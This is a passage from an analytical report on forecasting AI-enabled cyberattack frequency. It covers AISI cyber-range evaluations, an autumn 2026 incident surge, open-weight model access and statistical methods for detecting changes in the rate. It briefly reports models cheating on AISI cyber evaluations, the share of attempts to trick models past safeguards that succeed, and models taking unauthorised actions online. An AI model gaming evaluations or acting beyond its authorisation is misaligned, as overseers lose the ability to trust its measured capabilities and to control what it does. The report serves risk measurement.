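| 36 | 23 | 202 | 91 |

If AI capability grows steadily, a forecaster can extend the past trend, although attack frequency may still rise suddenly when AI becomes able to complete the hardest step of an attack. After a jump, the forecaster has to correct the estimated capability level once but can keep the old growth rate. An acceleration is worse for long forecasts because the error keeps growing until the forecaster changes the growth rate too. One result far above the trend fits both a jump and an acceleration, and only results from later models can distinguish them.

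### The break in spring 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Human experts timed over a third of them, and AISI relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

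The calculation uses a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to these results and finding the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. AISI uses a success rate of 80%. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

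In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April, and the two models were well above both trends.

A very rough calculation puts the April models about 7 months ahead of the faster trend and 17 months ahead of the slower one. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, puts the horizon of the best models at about two hours, compared with 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 under the same token limit. That increase is 2.9 doublings, which would take 14 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, only about six and a half months before the April models. The true lead may be smaller, because Sonnet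 4.5 was not quite the best model of its day at hacking, or larger, because the April models were near the limit of what the test could measure.

AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. We can tell from these scores that a model is above a certain level, but not how far above. In July, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some results.

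The token limit matters even more than the shortage of long tasks. With 50 million tokens per task, the frontier time horizon was about 14 hours instead of two, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a tight limit hides some of their progress, and the measured doubling time depends partly on the limit chosen. A real attacker can use more than 2.5 million tokens on a valuable target, so AISI's headline figures probably understate both the level of capability and how fast it is growing.

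### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by a similar amount, with no plateau observed.

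None of the seven finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed the industrial range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are much easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also built in a route to the goal. These results show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but they don't test whether it can get past a security team.

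Completion rates also make progress look more sudden than it is. If an attack has 30 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it finishes the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model can retry, but a modest gain in reliability can still move a cyber range from unsolved to routinely solved. That change matters a great deal to a victim, but it can't be converted into a number of months ahead of a trend.

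### The steadier trend in software

METR's data show much less of a break. Using those data, AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview, the model that broke AISI's own cyber trend, only shortened the doubling time to 4.0 months.

Software progress had been speeding up before that. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and reported no very large jumps. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,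 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

This could mean that hacking ability jumped while general software skill only accelerated. The two are related, but a model might have improved especially at writing exploits. METR's test may also have been too easy to reveal a jump. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability, and METR (2026) had noted in January that people had timed only 5 of the test's 31 longest tasks. Adding one model also has little effect on a trend line fitted to many. The software results are therefore good evidence against a sudden leap in all abilities, but weak evidence against one in hacking.

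### Whether the break became a new trend

Later models kept improving. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that by August 2026 four publicly released models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. In September the security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase in overall cyber capability but small gains on individual skills, where the older model had little room left to improve. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, and the score for evading detection rose from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

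AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route in. It models a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The goal was to take administrative control of the research domain. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

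The models devised their own experiments and built or repaired tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was still easier than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that no security team responded to the attack, some Windows password protections were off, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This may be why GPT-6 Astra could beat AISI's hardened network but not Irregular's fully hardened targets.

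A general measure of ability rose much less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, was 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. This small rise accompanied a change from total failure to total success on Zero Energy. The index does not measure hacking, but the contrast is what one would expect if success depends on passing a threshold.

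Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the development a step change outright in the title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The evidence for spring 2026 supports that description, at least relative to AISI's own trend. Progress since then has clearly not fallen back to the 8-month doubling time, because a single fourfold jump followed by slow growth would hardly have produced Zero Energy's results by November. But it is hard to say whether the doubling time is now shorter than 4.7 months, because the old test ran out of difficult tasks and results on new ranges do not fit on the same scale. A forecaster should probably assume a jump in level followed by growth at least as fast as before, and give the doubling time a wide range.

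### What attackers can obtain

All of these results are for the best models with their safeguards off. But past and future attack counts reflect the tools attackers can use at the time.

AI companies have held back some of the strongest models. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI offered its specialised GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals. Such restrictions delay wider access to these capabilities by months at most if other companies' models catch up, as CAISI's count of four public models in August suggests.

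Public models have safeguards against misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with prohibited hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. But attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than this. A long attack also requires many prohibited requests, so getting one through is seldom enough.

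Many attackers use public models anyway. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, the kind of work the ranges test. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. The study includes only people Anthropic caught, and it ends before the April models. It suggests that most attackers at the time used much less capability than the models had.

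They can also avoid the safeguards altogether by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw those copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best of these models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Some are also very cheap to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model, so the price of one Opus run buys about 70 DeepSeek runs.

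Open models still lagged in July, and it was not yet clear whether they could reproduce the spring jump. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the cyber range The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the range once in 10 attempts. In a separate test with 41 tasks, models had to write exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

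Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely closed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. That is within the earlier range, but there was now an open model at the level of the post-jump frontier. If the lag holds, an open model able to solve Zero Energy could appear in the first half of 2027. A one-year insurance policy sold in December 2026 would then cover attacks using a capability that was not freely available when the policy was sold.

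### Smooth research and sudden access

Attackers who rely on open-weight models are limited to the best one published so far, and their ability jumps when a better one appears. If research doubled capability smoothly every four months, but a new leading open model came out only every eight months, attackers' capability would stay level for eight months and then quadruple on the day of the release. In practice the jumps are irregular. The leading open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, and a few weeks later Kimi K3 averaged 17.

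A leak could produce a larger step, because it removes the lag between closed and open models. If open models are six months behind and someone publishes a stolen copy of the best closed model, attackers gain six months of progress at once. With the same four-month doubling time, their capability multiplies by about 2.8 (2^(6/4)), with no change in the pace of research. The NSA exploits that spread in 2017 had likewise existed for years before they leaked.

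New software around a model can have a similar effect. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers combining automated hacking frameworks, meant for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new capability. A forecaster who watched only for new kinds of attack would therefore have missed the change. In the earlier formula, AI was raising a, the number of attacks per able actor, more than c, the share of actors able to attack.

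## Did attack frequency jump in autumn 2026?

AI models improved quickly from 2022 through 2025, but *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that the overall frequency of claims at Coalition, a cyber insurer, stayed relatively stable over those years. This is the best evidence that base rates held while AI improved. An insurer that priced its 2025 policies from the 2022 claims rate would have got frequency about right.

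Insurance claims are good data for this purpose because insurers know how many policies they have sold and policyholders have a strong financial incentive to report losses. But claims cover only attacks that cost enough to be worth claiming for, and policyholders' defences may have improved at the same time as attackers' tools. Stable claims therefore don't rule out a rise in attempted attacks.

Business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into someone's email inbox, was the exception. Coalition's claims of this kind became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and continued to rise into 2026. Such a rise is easy to miss in the total. If, hypothetically, these claims made up 30% of all claims, a 30% rise would add only 9% to the total. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed, because it can now write the phishing messages and search the inboxes, which criminals used to do by hand.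 EvilTokens, an AI-assisted phishing service, emerged in February 2026, so it could have helped sustain the rise but not start it.

### The autumn counts

Recorded incidents then rose sharply in autumn 2026, in what the press called "Black October". They rose about ninefold in Japan. Elsewhere, the increase more often ranged from a third to a doubling, and some security firms saw no increase.

Reuters conducted the widest survey, asking 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October. Many put the increase in breaches between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The firms did not all count the same thing or compare October with the same period.

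| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated | Fivefold |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Threefold |
| Sygnia | Attacks | October 2025 | Threefold |
| Cisco | Incidents | 2026 average | More than double |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | +72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or similar | About +67% |
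| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | +60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | +41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | +27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

A comparison with the previous October rules out a seasonal peak, but any increase it shows includes a year of ordinary growth. Steady growth of 2.9% a month would produce the 41% increase that Rapid7 reported, and one of the company's vice presidents described "a year-long climb in volume". Cisco's comparison with its 2026 average is better evidence of a sudden rise, because its October figure was more than double that average. Growth of 2.9% a month would have put October only about 14% above the average for the year so far.

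Requests for help probably overstate the rise. Sygnia's chief executive said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Most of those victims presumably called someone else, so several firms could count the same breach. Counts of cases handled probably understate the rise, because staffing limits how many cases a firm can take on.

The firms also sell protection or emergency help and gain from public alarm, so their more restrained reports are hard to dismiss. Sophos and Huntress saw no more incidents than a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 saw more lower-level intrusions, while severe incidents stayed level. If that pattern is typical, minor attacks increased much more than the attacks that cost insurers most.

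### Ninefold in Japan

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, reported the largest measured rise. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access) counts the reports businesses filed about actual or suspected leaks. These reports arrive sooner than most breach data because companies must file within three to five days of discovering a leak.

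| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was about nine times the spring rate. Frequency had already been rising before October. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) gives 1,256 reports for the fiscal year to March 2026, or about 105 a month, and April was already well above that average. But this growth was far too slow to explain the October rate. If reports had grown by another 29%, as they did in September, there would have been about 200 in the first 16 days of October.

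A jump of the same size appears in Tokyo Shoko Research's count of the personal data leaks and losses that listed companies and their subsidiaries disclose. Monthly totals were between 10 and 19 through September, then 109 in October, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). October accounted for more than half of the year's 215 cases, and the previous full-year record was 189. The same breach can appear in both Japanese series, so they are not independent confirmation.

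Base rates from a long record can be badly wrong for very large leaks. From 2012 to 2025, Tokyo Shoko Research found three leaks of 10 million records or more, a base rate of about 0.2 a year. There were ten in the first ten months of 2026. Six came in October, but four had already happened by the end of September, far above the base rate.

Britain's evidence is qualitative. The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. On 3 November, however, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency was forecasting a sharp rise in incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Even specialists apparently took about two months to recognise the change.

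### How much two fortnights can show

Marsh, a large insurance broker, published a simple comparison. Its clients reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The ratio is 105 / 48, or about 2.2. If incidents are independent and follow the Poisson model, an approximate 95% interval for the true ratio is

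exp( ln(105/48) ± 1.96 × √(1/105 + 1/48) )

The square root is 0.174, which gives an interval of about 1.6 to 3.1. Taken at face value, this interval means that frequency rose by at least half and that chance alone is a very poor explanation.

Incidents are not independent, however. One flaw in a common product, or one break-in at a supplier, can produce many incidents in the same week. Suppose each cause produces four incidents among Marsh's clients. The 105 incidents then carry only as much information as about 26 independent ones, the standard error doubles, and the interval widens to between 1.1 and 4.3. With clusters of six, the interval would include 1, which means no change.

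The choice of fortnights also matters. There are 12 fortnights from late May to the end of October. If incidents arrived independently at a constant average of 75 a fortnight, the busiest of the 12 would typically have about 89 and the quietest about 61, a ratio of 1.5. If they came in clusters of four at the same average rate, the typical extremes would be about 103 and 47. The ratio would then be 2.2, the same as Marsh's, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

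This is a worst case. Marsh may not have picked the quietest fortnight for comparison, and late October was recent when it released the figures. Still, the two counts alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing alongside the other October counts, and counts for the ten fortnights in between would be more useful than any further analysis of these two.

### The PHP flaws

The most obvious shared cause was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server or read passwords from its memory without logging in. Howard (2026) reports in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* that PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes on 21 October, and that attempted attacks surged within hours and soon ran into the millions. Most attempts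 presumably fail, but PHP is also built into products whose owners cannot fix it themselves and may not know it is there.

The PHP flaws could account for much of the late-October increase. The fixes came out in the middle of Marsh's second fortnight. If 36 or more of the 105 incidents came from these flaws, the interval for the ratio of the remaining incidents to May's 48 would include 1.

They cannot explain how the surge started. Japan's count of 830 reports ended on 16 October, five days before the fixes came out, and the NCSC dates the British rise from September. Some attackers might have known of the flaws earlier, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation when the fixes were released. Lake (2026) reports in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* that CISA confirmed active attacks five days after the fixes and gave federal agencies until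 29 October to repair their systems.

Japan's reports probably had some shared causes of their own. A single attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and when a company has outsourced its data processing, both it and its contractor may report the same event. IPA's *不正アクセスによる個人情報漏えい等の被害にあわれた方の相談受付強化について* (2026), a notice from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also mentions exploited flaws in web systems and intrusions through suppliers. The 830 reports may therefore come from far fewer attacks.

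Forecasters would be wrong to remove the PHP incidents and treat the rest as the true rate. Researchers found the PHP flaws, which were about ten years old, with the help of AI models. If AI keeps turning up old flaws in widely used software, there will be more such episodes. The NCSC's annual report gives some reason to expect that, since the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. These discoveries would raise the long-run frequency of attacks, even though each would look like a one-off.

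### Noticing more attacks

Part of the rise could come from people noticing and reporting a larger share of attacks. Martin reports that the AI tools behind many of the British cases are easy to spot because they make so much noise on a network. If defenders had noticed half of all attacks before October and every one in October, recorded incidents would double with no increase in attacks. That could explain most of the rises in the Reuters survey, though detection is unlikely to have improved so much in a month.

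Better detection could not produce a ninefold rise unless defenders had previously missed at least eight attacks in nine. Fuller reporting could also raise the count only so far. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. If Japanese companies had also reported only 15% of attacks and then began to report all of them, the count would rise by a factor of 6.7. They probably reported a larger share to begin with, because Japanese law requires these reports, so the increase would be smaller.

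Press coverage and official warnings may still have prompted some companies to check their systems. On 7 October, near the middle of the 16-day count, the Japanese regulator issued a public alert about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026). Daily counts would show whether reports rose mainly after that date.

The size of the leaks is a better test of whether the rise came mainly from changes in reporting. More diligent reporting should add mostly small leaks, because a company would struggle to overlook or hide one affecting over a million people. But daily reports of leaks affecting 100,000 people or fewer rose to about 7 times their spring rate, while reports of leaks affecting more than a million rose to about 18 times theirs. The second figure rests on only 22 reports, some of which may describe the same event, and the regulator's data are preliminary. Even so, we would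 not expect this pattern if the main change had been in reporting.

Seasonality is also a weak explanation for Japan's October figure. If every October were this high, the other eleven months would need to have almost no reports for the yearly total to be 1,256.

### Was AI the cause?

Showing that AI caused the surge is harder than showing that it happened. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure (Kobie, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, 2026). Japan's National Cybersecurity Office was more cautious, describing AI as a possible aid to choosing targets and breaking in (ScanNetSecurity, *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性*, 2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada,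 thought "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents reported to the broker, which is an informed judgement but not a count.

Investigators mostly have to infer AI use from what an attacker leaves behind. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the main clues: malware that sends requests to a language model, signs that a coding agent wrote the software, and actions too fast for a person. Attackers can hide or fake these clues, and many victims never investigate deeply enough to find them. The clearest evidence is in AI companies' logs, which record what a user asked a model to do, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such logs. Failing to find proof that an attack used AI is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't.

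Proof that an attacker used AI does not establish uplift either, because uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. A criminal who asks a chatbot to improve a phishing message might well have sent a worse one anyway. As AI becomes an ordinary tool for writing software, nearly every attack may involve it, even if attacks become no more frequent.

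The timing and type of the attacks are the better evidence that AI caused the rise. The rise followed the spread of free automated hacking frameworks. The NCSC identified one called Artex as the most prominent, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, which fits the view that AI mainly let existing attackers try many more targets. Rapid7 found that minor intrusions increased while severe ones did not, which also fits this view.

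The surge was uneven, which suggests that AI was not its only cause. Attackers everywhere could obtain the same tools, yet reports in Japan rose ninefold while Huntress and Sophos saw no increase in incidents. Some of that gap could come from differences in customers and in what each source counts. Shared suppliers and local software flaws probably explain much of the rest, although AI may also have made those flaws easier to find and exploit. AI was probably a major cause, but nobody can yet say how much of the increase would have happened without it.

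The name "Black October" is a poor guide to the cause, because press accounts used it for quite different events. Lake includes incidents caused by human error and others in which AI companies' own models took unauthorised actions on the internet.

### Counting published reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, is meant to list every published case in which attackers used AI. It has 5 cases from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. These totals count the cases that someone noticed, linked to AI and wrote up, so they don't directly measure the growth of AI-assisted attacks.

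Any of those steps can change the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. A single announcement can also add several entries. All five cases from February 2024 involve state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed together, and make up nearly a fifth of that year's total. The early entries also include many scams with faked voices or video, in which nobody broke into a computer.

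The ledger's growth did not speed up in 2026 either. At the pace so far, the full year would bring about 200 cases, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. The annual total tripled in 2025 and grew more than fivefold in 2024. The slower growth in 2026 does not show that attacks slowed down, because few attacks get a detailed public account and those accounts take time to appear. Japan's regulator received 830 reports in 16 days, nearly three times the 289 cases in the ledger, which covers the whole world over almost four years.

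The ledger is more useful for showing what attackers have done with AI at least once. Its editors rate 146 of the 289 cases "confirmed", meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said that AI was used and gave evidence. But only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

The mix of cases has changed as well. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%), and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). A general increase in reporting cannot explain this rise, because it would have raised all kinds of case together. Selection could still explain part of it, since an attack that an AI ran by itself makes a better story than one in which a criminal used a chatbot to translate an email. AI has most likely taken on more of the work in real attacks, but the ledger cannot show how often such attacks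 happen.

### Data that would show whether the rise lasts

A regime change would keep attack frequency high even after organisations had patched the October flaws, whereas a spike would fade as they patched them. Both begin with the same sharp rise, so data up to November are not enough to tell them apart.

Japan's monthly reports will be an early test of whether the surge lasts, but the comparison has to allow for earlier growth. Reports rose by about 13% a month from April to September, and at that pace they would reach about 620 in March 2027. A March count of 200 or 300 would therefore point to a temporary spike. A count near 620 would mean that frequency had returned to its earlier trend, even though it would be more than three times the April 2026 count. Early October's daily rate, sustained for a full month, would give about 1,600, and a March count near that would be strong evidence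 of a lasting jump.

Grouping incidents by the flaw or supplier behind them would help even more. Forecasters could then see whether the number of separate causes had risen or a few causes had produced many reports. Incidents involving PHP flaws should decline as owners install the fixes. If the total stays high during that decline, new weaknesses must be replacing the old ones.

The most valuable figures for insurers will be claims per policy for the last quarter of 2026 and the first half of 2027, from companies such as Coalition that can compare them with several stable years. Claims per policy have a fixed denominator, and press attention distorts them less than it distorts incident counts. But claims may lag behind attacks. Sygnia's chief executive described a ransomware gang that was so busy it asked a victim who was ready to pay to wait. Some October break-ins may not lead to claims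 until well into 2027, and some never will.

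## How can statistical methods adapt when the attack rate changes?

An insurer that suspects the attack rate has changed has to decide how much of its old data to keep. The few months of recent data reflect current conditions, but their average is noisy. Including older data makes the average steadier but may pull it toward conditions that no longer exist. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that it is often better to keep some data from before the change than to drop all of it.

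They judge a forecast by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Adding older months to an average increases the bias, because the old rate was different, but it usually reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a forecaster averages n₁ months from before the change, when the rate was λ₁, and n₂ months from after it, when the rate is λ₂. If counts follow the Poisson model, the expected squared error of the estimated rate is

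(n₁ / (n₁ + n₂))² × (λ₂ − λ₁)² + (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the effect of chance. The table gives the square root of the total, in attacks per month, for an old rate of 100 and three months of new data.

| New monthly rate | 3 new months only | 3 new and 3 old | 3 new and 60 old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 105 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
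| 110 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 8.2 | 50 | 95 |

Keeping the old data makes forecasts much worse after the attack rate doubles, but after a 5% rise, keeping all five years works better than discarding them. Cyber incidents also come in clusters, which makes old data more valuable. If monthly counts had ten times the Poisson variance, keeping all 63 months would be better even after a 10% rise, with an error of about 10 instead of 19.

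Pesaran and Timmermann reach the same conclusion for a broader class of models, finding that old data help most when the change is small and recent, and when the old data are less noisy than the new. But forecasters rarely know the date or size of a change, and usually estimate both badly. One of Pesaran and Timmermann's solutions is to average the forecasts from windows of several lengths. Three months after the attack rate doubles from 100 to 200, windows of 3, 12 and 60 months give estimates of 200, 125 and 105, which average 143. That is still much too low, but forecasters can calculate it without knowing when the rate changed. Pesaran and Timmermann expect averaging to work best for small changes, and a single well-chosen window to work best for large and obvious ones.

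Their analysis also assumes that no further break occurs before the end of the forecast period. That assumption is hard to justify for a one-year insurance policy when AI companies release stronger models every few months.

The best window of past data can also differ between types of attack. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* found that recorded privacy violations, identity fraud and data breaches became less frequent over time, but could not rule out a rise in extortion and phishing.

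### Giving recent months more weight

Exponential smoothing avoids a sharp cut-off between data to keep and data to drop. Each month the forecaster calculates

new estimate = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous estimate

With α = 0.3, the latest month has a weight of 30%, the month before it 21%, the one before that 14.7%, and so on. If attacks rise from 100 to 200 a month, the estimate rises to 130 after one month, 151 after two and about 166 after three.

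The drawback is that the estimate is noisier when the attack rate is steady. At a constant rate λ, its standard error is √(λα / (2 − α)), which is 4.2 for a rate of 100, compared with 1.3 for a 60-month average.

| Method | Estimate three months after a rise from 100 to 200 | Standard error while the rate is steady at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60-month average | 105 | 1.3 |
| 12-month average | 125 | 2.9 |
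| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 127 | 2.3 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 166 | 4.2 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.6 | 194 | 6.5 |
| Latest month only | 200 | 10 |

Smoothing with α = 0.1 beats the 12-month average on both measures, but otherwise a faster method is generally a noisier one.

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have long argued for methods similar to using only the latest month when forecasting after a break. Many standard models pull each forecast back towards a long-run average. Suppose a forecaster always predicts a count halfway between the latest one and the old average of 100. After the rate rises to 200, the forecaster predicts a fall to 150 every month, but the count stays at 200. In *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, Hendry (2004) describes how forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after a shift in the average.

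Hendry's remedy is differencing, or modelling changes from one period to the next instead of levels. The simplest version predicts that next month will equal this month, so it recovers one month after the break. Differencing twice predicts that next month will equal this month's count plus the latest change. This works well if attacks grow by a steady amount each month, but after a one-off jump from 100 to 200 it predicts 300.

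Differencing also increases forecast errors when the attack rate is steady. At a constant rate of 100, the typical error is about 10 for the 60-month average, 14 for the no-change forecast and 24 for the twice-differenced one. *Robust approaches to forecasting*, by Castle and Clements, also examines the effect of measurement errors in the latest data. Late reports are a serious source of such errors in cyber data, so forecasters need to correct for them before using any of these methods. The correction matters more for methods that respond faster to new data.

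### An alarm for small, persistent rises

Instead of always favouring recent data, a forecaster can keep the long average until there is good evidence of a change. The classic tool is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page developed in the 1950s for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score:

score = max(0, previous score + latest count − k)

The constant k lies between the normal rate and the higher rate the forecaster wants to detect. In normal times most counts are below k, so the score keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise, most counts are above k and the excess accumulates until the score passes a threshold h and triggers an alarm. For Poisson counts, the best k for detecting a rise from a normal rate λ₀ to a higher rate λ₁ is (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀).

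The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used, makes a convenient test. According to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), CISA added 245 flaws in 2025, or 20.4 a month. To detect a 50% rise in that monthly rate, k should be about 25.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws added | CUSUM score with k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 17 | 0 |
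| February | 28 | 3 |
| March | 26 | 4 |
| April | 31 | 10 |
| May | 21 | 6 |
| June | 23 | 4 |
| July | 26 | 5 |
| August | 31 | 11 |
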